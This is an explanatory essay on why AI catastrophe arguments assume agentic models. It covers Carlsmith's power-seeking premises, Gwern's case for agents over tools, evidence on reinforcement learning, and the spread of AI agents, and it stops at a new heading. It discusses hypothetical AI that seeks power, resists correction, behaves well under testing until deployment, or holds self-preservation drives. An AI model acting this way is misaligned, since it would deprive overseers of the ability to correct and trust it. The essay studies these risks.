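# Why AI alignment scenarios so often assume agentic models

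## What an agentic model is and where the assumption enters arguments about AI catastrophe

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. Much of its literature consists of threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how AI could cause serious harm, in the worst case the extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity. Most of these accounts concern an agentic model, which is an AI model that, to a greater or lesser degree, makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives. The model causes harm because its objectives are wrong and it is good at achieving them. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two influential arguments for catastrophic risk, one of which, the Problem of Power-Seeking, has this form. According to this argument, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely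 to seek power in dangerous ways to pursue their goals.

Much useful software does not fit such a story. A map program finds an excellent route across a city but does nothing to make anyone arrive. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted such tools with agents and suggested that advanced AI might remain a tool. If a program can be very good at a hard task without having any goal, the assumption in catastrophe scenarios that AI has goals needs some justification.

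Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts a misaligned agent with a melted-down nuclear plant. Contamination from the plant spreads and is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up, whereas a capable planner with the wrong objective would work against people trying to correct it. Carlsmith grants that systems that do not seek power can still do great damage, but the power they already have limits that damage, and they do not resist when people try to stop them. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

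Writers on AI catastrophe thus assume agency partly because they expect developers to build agentic models, and partly because agency lets a fault stay ahead of attempts to repair it. Agency also appears because writers chose to study it. Carlsmith chose power-seeking as his subject, and his estimate leaves out scenarios in which AI empowers the wrong people or misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power.

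### What counts as an agent

Philosophers have long defined agency by what goes on inside the agent. On Donald Davidson's account from the 1960s, a person acts when a desire and a fitting belief together cause what they do. For example, a commuter boards the 8:10 train because they want to be at work by nine and believe the train will get them there on time. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that this account leaves out intentions. An intention settles what a person will do until they have reason to reconsider, and it leads to further intentions, such as buying a ticket. To be an agent in this sense, a machine needs more than a model of the world and a ranking of possible outcomes. It also needs a mechanism that commits it to a course of action and keeps it on that course.

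Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) instead defined agency by prediction. An observer assumes that a system has the beliefs and desires that would make sense in its position, and predicts that it will act rationally. If such predictions are reliably correct, the system is an agent in the only sense Dennett thought worth having. People who play against a chess program routinely reason this way. The test is useful for modern AI because nobody has to find a desire among billions of numerical parameters. However, very simple devices also pass it, and it is hard to apply to a system that nobody has yet built or observed.

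Carlsmith uses the term "agentic planning", which borrows from both traditions. A system plans agentically when it uses a model of how actions lead to outcomes, picks actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria, and carries them out. He requires only that the system match this description closely enough for predictions based on it to be accurate.

Carlsmith's definition is broad. It does not require a system to store its objective as an explicit function, maximise expected utility, plan all the time, or have objectives that are simple, long-term or constant. A system that can only answer questions may qualify, and so may a collection of parts that do not plan individually. Carlsmith gives the example of an automated chief executive made up of four programs. One drafts business plans, another predicts each plan's effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would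 find the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits it into sub-tasks. Together the programs pursue higher earnings within the law, though none of them does so alone.

Under this definition, the game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero are agentic planners, and Carlsmith thinks various self-driving cars are too. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill are not. He leaves open the case of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, because a system can write out a plan without using it to choose its own outputs. For example, a model prompted with the opening words of an excellent business plan will produce the plan without necessarily pursuing it. Carlsmith also lists a lack of clarity about these concepts among the most likely ways that arguments like his could mislead.

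### Agency by degrees

A yes-or-no definition of agency is little help in comparing systems. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation LawZero, proposes a capable predictor without goals. It treats agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system favours some outcomes over others, all else being equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what the system knows. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, and Fornasiere and colleagues expect that removing any one would cut the risk substantially. Without a goal, a system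 has no reason to use its affordances in any particular direction. A system with no affordances cannot affect the world, however intelligent or goal-directed it is. The claim about affordances is less secure, because a system that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who act on its answers.

Goal-directedness is the pillar that needs the most explanation, and it depends on how developers train language models. In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous quantity of text to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its penalty is −log *p*, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty. The penalty depends only on how well the prediction matched the text, not on what anyone would do after reading the prediction.

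Reinforcement learning (RL) instead trains a model using scores. The model produces an answer or a series of actions, and a human rater, another model or an automatic test scores the result. Training then makes high-scoring answers and actions more likely, which raises the expected score. When the score depends on an outcome, such as a program that runs or a game won, training strengthens behaviour that brings about that outcome.

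Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier trained purely to give accurate probabilities favours no outcome, but acquires a slight preference if its designers count errors on one class double. They also say that a language model fitted to human text is not goal-directed as a predictor. It easily becomes so through reinforcement learning, training to follow instructions, or just a context that sets a goal, because people pursue goals and the model imitates people. Carlsmith, however, thinks that planning could in principle arise even inside a model trained only to predict the next token.

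Four familiar systems spread out widely on these scales.

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence | Agentic planning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Switches a heater on and off | One fixed temperature | Almost none | No, because it has no model from which to plan |
| Chess program | Legal moves on a board | Strong, but confined to the game | Very high at chess, none elsewhere | Yes |
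| Chatbot | Text that a person reads | Some, mostly from training after pretraining | Broad | Hard to tell from the text alone |
| Coding agent | Edits files, runs commands, reads the results | Strong for as long as the task lasts | Broad | Yes, once it has a task |

The chess program plans toward a goal with superhuman skill, but nobody worries about it because its model of the world includes only the chessboard. The coding agent and the chatbot may run on the same underlying model. They differ largely in the software around that model and the training that prepared it to use the software.

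### Acting, pursuing a task, and having goals of one's own

Writers use the word "agent" for several distinct situations. One is a model inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and act in repeated steps. A scaffold expands what the model can do but does little to determine its goals. For example, a firm could run a model in a loop that opens each incoming invoice, copies the total into a spreadsheet and goes on to the next. That model acts all day without a plan connecting one invoice to another.

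A model may also pursue a goal that somebody gave it. A coding agent fixing a bug forms a hypothesis, changes a file, runs the tests, reads the error and tries something else. Its behaviour makes sense only in light of its goal, but that goal came from the user and lapses when the work is done. Carlsmith says in a footnote that a system can be an agentic planner once it has a task and have no ongoing objectives when it has none.

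A model could also have lasting goals of its own, which it would carry from task to task and which might conflict with what its user asked for. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) sees a conceptual paradox at the core of AI research because researchers have never settled whether they are building tools for human goals or autonomous beings with their own motivations. He describes today's language models as passive, lacking the internal drives that animals have. But he expects any generally intelligent agent to need such drives, including self-preservation, because no human can specify a task so completely that the agent never has to generate its own goals.

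Minai is right that a useful agent must invent sub-goals when its instructions are incomplete. But this does not show that it needs drives that outlast the task. For that step he relies on animals, the only general intelligences anyone has been able to study. Carlsmith warns against this kind of inference. His impression is that people have a poor record when they argue that machines will need a capability because humans use it for the same task. For example, many expected automated driving to require a broad understanding of what is going on, but the self-driving cars of 2021 had little of it.

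The catastrophe scenarios require a model with a goal that concerns outcomes in the world and extends far enough ahead for gaining power to be useful. Where the goal came from matters less. A scaffold alone is not enough, because it gives a model the means to act but no motive. Lasting goals of the wrong sort would be enough in a sufficiently capable model. The disputed case is a model working on a goal that a person assigned, where the answer depends mostly on how much time the model has. Carlsmith points out that a model with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from breaking into extra computers, but might not have time to break in and use them. A model instructed to help a company grow over five years would have plenty of time.

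One important exception is scenarios in which a model behaves well under testing so that its developers will release it, and misbehaves afterwards. Carlsmith noted in 2021 that such a system must plan far enough ahead for its own deployment to matter to its goals. A goal that ends with the test gives a model no reason to delay misbehaving, so these scenarios depend on goals that persist from one setting to the next.

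### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report still makes it easy to see how much the argument depends on agency, because he broke the argument into premises and assigned a probability to each. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. According to Forethought's profile page, *Joe Carlsmith*, he now works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude.

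The argument concerns what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It also plans agentically, using a model of the world good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve. This last condition excludes AlphaGo. Each probability below is conditional on the premises before it, and all of them apply to the years up to 2070.

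| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
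| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first premise includes agency by definition, since a system that does not plan is not an APS system, however capable it is. In the second premise, agency is part of a prediction about what people will build. The later premises also depend on agency, because a fault in a system's objectives can lead to power-seeking only if the system has objectives.

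Carlsmith bases the 80% on his expectation that planning and strategic awareness will be necessary, or at least very helpful, for many tasks people want done. He uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest way to make one is from flammable wood, he counts that as an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer fireproof ones. The 80% therefore also covers agency that arises because the available training methods favour it, or as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. The remaining 20% mainly covers the possibility that collections of specialised programs, or neural networks that do not plan in the relevant sense, will do nearly everything.

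He doubts the later premises more. He gives the third premise 40% because it is hard to control a system's objectives when training selects only for observed behaviour, but he hopes that training hard against visible power-seeking would help a lot and that ordinary testing would expose many problems before release. On the fifth premise, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the end of human control.

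Multiplying the six figures gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. Suppose a reader accepts the other five figures but puts the second premise, the one about agency, at 20% instead of 80%. The result is then 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.013, or about 1.3%, a quarter of the original estimate.

That calculation probably overstates how much the change reduces the risk. It counts every world without strong incentives as safe from this kind of catastrophe, but Carlsmith says his product is a lower bound. Somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, for instance, or systems that don't meet the APS definition might seek power anyway.

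An appendix to the report, in which Carlsmith restates the argument without the incentive premise, allows a rough correction. There he gives a 35% chance that safe APS systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. If that claim has a 40% chance when incentives are strong, and strong incentives have an 80% chance, then it has about a 15% chance when incentives are weak, since 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35. Lowering the chance of strong incentives to 20% reduces the 35% to 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.20. The shortened argument then gives 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.20, or 2.6%, compared with about 4.6% on his own figures. The 15% is only a rough estimate because he rounded his inputs heavily, but on this version, lowering the chance of strong incentives from 80% to 20% roughly halves the risk instead of quartering it.

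These numbers are all uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate of the overall probability had risen above 10%.

### The 2025 prerequisites

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith revisited what must be true of an AI for it to seek power in the way these scenarios describe. He separates conditions that the 2021 definition had treated as one.

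Four of them concern agency. The AI must be able to search over plans, choose between them by some criteria and execute them. Its behaviour in the case at hand must come from such planning, since a language model may be able to plan but produce its output in some other way. It must be coherent enough over time to finish the plan it chose instead of abandoning it for another priority. And its search must include plans that involve seizing power, because it cannot choose a plan it has not considered.

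Two more conditions concern motivation. Some of the AI's goals must be about consequences in the world, and those goals must extend far enough into the future for power to be worth having.

The last part of the argument concerns the AI's incentives. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals require the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. It shows at most that power would be of some use to the AI, and Carlsmith concedes that he left the idea too vague in some of his earlier work. The AI will seek power only if it prefers that, overall, to its best alternative. He compares the AI to an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company with even odds of success. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money for a life on the run, how content she is with her job, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears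 getting caught. He argues that the older literature could skip most of these considerations because it assumed an AI powerful enough to take over easily and in many different ways. Such an AI need not fear failure, and it can usually find a way that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do.

Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already meet many of the agency and motivation conditions, and that by default future ones will meet them or come close. He is much less sure about the incentives, even for superintelligent systems. He also thinks it likely that people could get a lot of useful intellectual work from AIs that lack one or more of the conditions, such as AIs that plan only a short way ahead. He still expects agents, mainly because AI companies are trying to build good assistants and employees, which have to plan and follow through.

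## Why developers build agents instead of tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since updated), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen makes a fuller case than Carlsmith's for expecting companies to build agents. He was responding to Holden Karnofsky, who said that a tool and an agent differ in the last step of a program. Both work out which action would score best on some measure, but the tool then displays that action and its likely effects, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought advanced AI might remain a tool because programmers can usually separate working out the best action from carrying it out.

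Gwern gives two reasons to doubt that developers will stick to tools. A tool needs a person to approve or carry out its suggestions, which makes it slower and more expensive than an agent. And a program that chooses its own actions, including which data to collect and what to compute, learns and reasons better than one that does not. If he is right, a company that builds only tools will have more expensive and less intelligent products than competitors that build agents.

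### The cost of waiting for a person

People mostly want results. An investor reading stock tips, for example, wants the profit. Advice helps only if somebody acts on it, and that person needs time to do so.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how that time limits the overall speedup. If a fraction *p* of a job's time goes to a part that becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose an AI works for 50 minutes and a person then reviews the work for another 50, so *p* is 0.5.

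| Speed of the AI | Time with review | Time without review | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 100 minutes | 50 minutes | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 55 minutes | 5 minutes | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 50.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 101 times |

With the review in place, the job can at most double in speed, however fast the AI gets. Gwern gives the same limit for a high-frequency trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. The last column matters more for his argument. Dropping the reviewer only halves the time at the start, but it makes the job 101 times faster once the AI is 100 times faster. A company might accept many extra mistakes for that speedup.

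The reviewer may also stop contributing much. In advanced chess, where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the program do most of the play and chose among its suggestions. According to Gwern, teams increasingly won from about 2007 by exploiting mistakes by the human on the other side, some as trivial as a misclick. People who rarely do a job also lose the skill to check it.

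However, a company can have people review only some of the work. If the person in the example reviewed one job in ten, the average review time per job would fall from 50 minutes to 5. With an AI ten times faster than at the start, the average job would take 10 minutes instead of 55. So Amdahl's law is a good reason to expect companies to stop asking people to approve every step, but a weaker reason to expect them to give up supervision.

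Gwern also describes a product that became more goal-directed without gaining any new ways to act. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It then switched to an RL system that still only displayed suggestions but took into account how each one would affect what the viewer did later. The lead researcher on the project called this the largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

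### How acting helps a system learn

Gwern's argument about intelligence starts from the fact that some data is far more informative than the rest. Suppose one of 1,024 successive versions of a program introduced a bug, and every later version has it too. A programmer who tests version 512 learns which half of the history contains the change, and testing the middle of that half narrows it to a quarter. Since each test halves the number of remaining versions, ten tests are enough to find the version that introduced the bug.

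Now suppose the programmer has to choose the list of tests in advance. Only a test of version 300 can distinguish a bug that entered at version 300 from one that entered at version 301. The same holds for every neighbouring pair, so a list that is certain to find the bug must contain all 1,023 tests.

Gwern reports the general form of this result from a survey of active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program chooses its own examples. On a simple problem, the number of examples a program needs to reduce its error rate to ε is proportional to 1/ε if it receives them at random, and to log(1/ε) if it chooses them.

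The size of the gain depends on the problem. Because the versions are in order, each test rules out half of the remaining possibilities. If one of 1,024 unrelated files were corrupt, each check would rule out only one file, and using earlier results to choose the next check would not help. Many of the other gains Gwern lists are modest. For example, experiments become perhaps 50% more efficient when researchers adapt them along the way.

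Some skills are hard to learn from data that somebody else collected. Random robot-arm movements, for example, would probably include no successful grips for a system to learn from. Go programs trained only on human games responded badly to certain hopeless strategies because good players avoid those strategies, so the records contained almost no examples. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game had reached.

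But Gwern uses "action" very broadly. One of his main examples is attention, which lets a neural network give some parts of its input more weight than others. Another is software that tunes the settings of a training run. Both improve performance, but a text predictor with attention does not make and carry out plans. Much of his evidence therefore shows that flexible computation is useful, and tools can use it too. The search for the bug is closer to agency, but even there a tool could name the next version to test and leave the testing to a person. The tool would then interrupt that person ten times, so this example returns to the economic argument for agents.

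### The proof that agents include tools

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose only to communicate, as a tool does, so every strategy open to a tool is also open to an agent. The agent's best strategy therefore cannot do worse at the task than the tool's best strategy.

The proof is valid, but it concerns the best possible strategy, which training might not find. Gwern explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help, and that it operates long enough to make up for what it loses by exploring, or trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. He also concedes that agents can be harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

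An agent can safely explore by trial and error only in some fields. A coding agent can try a hundred bad fixes on a copy of a program and lose only computing time, but a system that sets drug doses cannot experiment on patients that way. It would have to learn from simulations or past records, which removes much of the advantage that Gwern attributes to agents.

*VIALS-AA* (2026) offers some evidence on whether agents learn when not to act. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, gave models 161 tasks on interpreting scientific images, with tools for running code and inspecting the images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, but Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. More intelligent models tended to make fewer calls. Current agents thus often take actions that achieve little, though the better ones seem to do this less, as the proof requires.

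The proof also depends on what *V* measures. If *V* measures only task success, an agent that scores one point higher than a tool counts as better even if it occasionally deletes a customer's records. Someone who cares about such accidents can accept the proof and still prefer the tool.

### How much ability comes from prediction

In 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from learning to predict static data. Barak did not deny that agents are useful or that people would build them. He compared a pretrained language model to a forklift for intelligence. On his account, developers use 99.9% of the computation for pretraining, then add a light adapter that turns the model into a chatbot or an agent. He thought most of the training had to work this way, since a model cannot go through trillions of training steps if it must act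 and wait for a reward each time.

If that is right, a developer who stopped after pretraining would still have a model that is nearly as intelligent, and Gwern would be left mainly with the economic argument.

The 99.9% figure no longer holds for every model. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the coding company Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold from its previous model and used more computation after pretraining than during it. Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on RL, according to *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026). Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still did better at coding and search because of the training that followed pretraining.

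This shift may be expensive for developers. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, describes it in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Ord argues that developers need roughly 10,000 times more RL to match the benefit of letting a model compute 100 times longer when it answers. Epoch AI responds that the data on this is thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

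Comparing a model before and after RL is a more direct test of what RL contributes than measuring how much computation it uses. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for mathematics, coding and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* tries.

The RL-trained models did better on a single try, but the models without RL overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its RL-trained version did. In one training run, success on the first try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell. Yue and colleagues also found that the original models already gave high probability to the solutions the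 trained models wrote. They concluded that RL had made the models more reliable at reaching solutions they could already produce, but had not taught them new ones.

This supports Barak, but less than it might seem to. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time. Its chance of at least one success in 256 tries is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, so by this measure the problem is well within its ability. But a user would still have to find the two or three correct answers among the 256. If RL raises the success rate to 60%, it makes the model useful, even though it adds no new ability in this sense. The higher success rate matters most for an agent, which often gets only one try at sending an email or changing a database.

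Later experiments found cases where RL did add something new. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a family of programming puzzles with a syntax that no model could have seen before. Their starting model solved none of them in 128 tries. Ordinary RL failed because the model never solved a puzzle and so never earned a reward. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 training steps, then improved abruptly and ended at 100%. The trained models still did badly on problems that needed a fundamentally different kind of solution.

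Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found both effects in chess. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on human games and then used RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced some wrong moves. This fits the view in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that RL sharpens what a model can already do and may unlock new behaviour near the limits of its competence. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) attributes the conflicting results to the length of training. RL first concentrates on solutions that already work, but with enough training it can also raise the probability of good solutions that the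 model rarely tried.

In these experiments, the model had only a puzzle or a question to interact with. Yue and colleagues had suggested that the lack of repeated interaction with an environment might explain their result. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this by training a model to use a search tool. Some of their questions needed two searches. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, the model must first find out who the director is. As in the search for the bug, it cannot choose the second query until it sees the answer to the first.

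Given 64 tries at each of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77 at least once and the RL-trained model solved 81. On mathematics without tools, both solved 84. The gain on sequential questions is weak evidence, because the RL-trained model solved five questions that the original could not and failed one that the original solved, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Comparing the RL-trained model with a copy trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training problems gives stronger evidence. The imitation-trained model solved only 73 questions. The RL-trained model solved nine that the imitation-trained model could not, and failed one that it solved. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in fifty.

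Barak is right that RL depends heavily on the predictor it starts from. Shen and colleagues could forecast a model's score after RL from how well it predicted human games beforehand, and models with more pretraining also improved faster. How best to divide computation between the two stages is less clear. For the smallest models Shen compared, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which pretraining always takes the largest share, and the best share for RL rises at first and then falls. But a predictor alone is a poor substitute for an agent, because RL supplies much of the reliability that people pay for, and sometimes new skills.

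Tools raise models' scores even when training stays the same. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 scored 42.7% on it without tools and 60.0% with them, according to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went from 56.8% to 64.7% when it could search the web and run code, according to an online summary titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. A model with web access could gain partly by finding the exam's answers online, so Anthropic blocked known sources of the answers and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it online.

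Someone reading these answers may see no difference between the two versions, since both take a question and return text, as a tool would. But one of them took perhaps dozens of actions before answering, and those actions made its answers more accurate. So a company that only wants to sell a better question-answering service still has a reason to build an agent.

### What companies built

AI companies have said openly that they want to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects several such statements. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year.

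*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed survey of the resulting products, documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Of these, 24 were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. The index also cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but it warns that such figures are prone to hype. It includes only products that act with some independence, so it cannot show what share of AI products are agents.

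Staufer and colleagues rate agents' independence on a five-level scale, from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only watches. Chat assistants mostly operate at levels 1 to 3, taking one set of actions and then waiting for the user. Browser agents, which operate websites for the user, reach levels 4 and 5. Employees are often closely involved in setting up business agents, which then run at levels 3 to 5, starting work whenever an email arrives or a database changes. The same assistant may operate at level 1 in an ordinary chat and at level 3 or higher for a "deep research" request.

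Companies have kept human approval mainly where mistakes could do serious harm. Some browser agents ask for permission only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Some coding agents ask before they edit files or run commands. Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, and four that run autonomously have none. For 25 of the 30, the developer has published no results from its own safety tests.

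OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and in December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune (December 2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, reports that Dots can browse, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. CNA (October 2026), in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

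AI companies also use agents heavily themselves. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, as Infobae (October 2026) reports in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*. Each engineer's daily output of code was over 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work, but with that much more code, each line must get less human attention.

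In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

An extreme case is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). If all of them ran the whole time, that is about a century of work for a single agent. Nobody could have approved each step, or needed to, because a computer can check a formal proof. Coding agents have a similar advantage, since automatic tests catch many of their mistakes. Progress has been fastest where machines can do much of the reviewing.

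### What slows the move to agents

Elsewhere, mistakes are harder to catch. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across a family of four related questions.

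Small error rates compound over a long task. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and any error is fatal, a 50-step task succeeds 0.97⁵⁰ of the time, or about 22%. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 95% of the time. Real agents do better than this calculation suggests because they notice and correct many of their own errors. Still, a model that seems nearly perfect in conversation can need supervision on long tasks.

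Supervision is worth paying for when it costs less than the failures it prevents. Suppose a review costs $50 and catches every failure, and the AI fails at 3% of jobs. The review pays for itself if the average failure costs more than $50/0.03, or about $1,700. If the failure rate drops to 0.3%, the threshold rises to about $17,000. So as agents become more reliable, companies should drop approval for tasks where failures cost little long before they drop it for tasks where failures cost a lot. The approval steps that Staufer and colleagues found at logins and payments fit this pattern.

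Speed can also make failures worse. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in under an hour. Gwern cites the case as a predictable result of competition, since a trading firm with many people in the loop would have been too slow to make money. The loss also gives firms a reason to keep some controls on their software.

Liability also discourages developers from building agents, partly because it is often unclear who would be responsible for an agent's mistake. A business agent may combine one company's model, another's platform and a customer's instructions. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform provider cannot foresee every use, while the customer cannot inspect the model. Third parties may also object. Amazon threatened legal action over Comet, the search company Perplexity's browser agent, because Comet did not identify itself as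 an agent.

Regulation, by contrast, can remove the competitive pressure. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. If every firm has to keep its reviewers, none loses business to a rival that has fired its own. The pressure remains between countries with different rules, and between their armed forces. Gwern concedes that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some areas, but he expects the pressure never to go away.

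In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods far more slowly than researchers invent them. They expect adoption to be especially slow where errors are dangerous. They also expect people to keep control, and more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. They think businesses have good reason to avoid agents that they cannot control well.

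People took up Muse and coding agents quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a slow transition in every area. But most mistakes in consumer errands and software are easy to undo, and Narayanan and Kapoor made their strongest predictions about areas such as medicine, where mistakes are harder to reverse. Their argument is about how fast agents spread and how closely people supervise them, so it gives little reason to think that developers will stop building them. Eric Drexler more directly disputes that developers will keep building general agents, since he expects many narrow services to do most of the work that people imagine such an agent doing.

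### Buying action without buying goals

Customers want systems that act, but few want a system with goals of its own. If a customer cancels a project, the agent should drop it at once, and an agent that kept working on it would be a defective product. When Staufer and colleagues call an agent autonomous, they mean only that it works without a person in the loop, and they say explicitly that they do not mean independent volition.

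Gwern's economic argument therefore supports only part of what the catastrophe scenarios assume. It gives developers strong reasons to build systems that plan and carry out long tasks, but no reason to want systems that hold on to a goal after the user has changed it. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that developers may get such systems anyway, because training an AI to be more effective also makes it more driven. Sales figures cannot settle that claim, since it is about the effects of training.

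The two kinds of demand are harder to separate as tasks get longer. A personal agent such as a Dot needs some lasting picture of what its user would like in order to act before anyone asks. An agent that runs a business for a year needs goals that last a year. Those goals still come from a person, but the agent may act on them for months without new instructions. It would then behave much like an agent with the same goals of its own, until somebody tried to change them.

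Keeping tasks short is one way to limit this. A person could set an agent's objectives every morning and let it plan only for that day. If giving instructions takes 10 minutes and the agent then works for 24 hours, the instructions take up less than 1% of the total time, so a company would gain almost nothing by dropping them. But if the agent becomes 100 times faster, it finishes the day's work in about 14 minutes, and the instructions take up about 41%. The company then has a reason to give instructions less often and for longer stretches of work.

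## Whether rational choice theory implies that capable systems have goals

The economic case for agents depends on what customers will pay for. An older argument, from rational choice theory, implies that goals would be hard to avoid whatever customers want. Its premise is that a capable system does not throw away things it values, and its conclusion is that such a system must act as though it were maximising a single numerical measure of value. If the argument is sound, a developer who tried to build a very capable tool without goals would either fail or end up with a system that has them.

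### The rational agent in economics and AI

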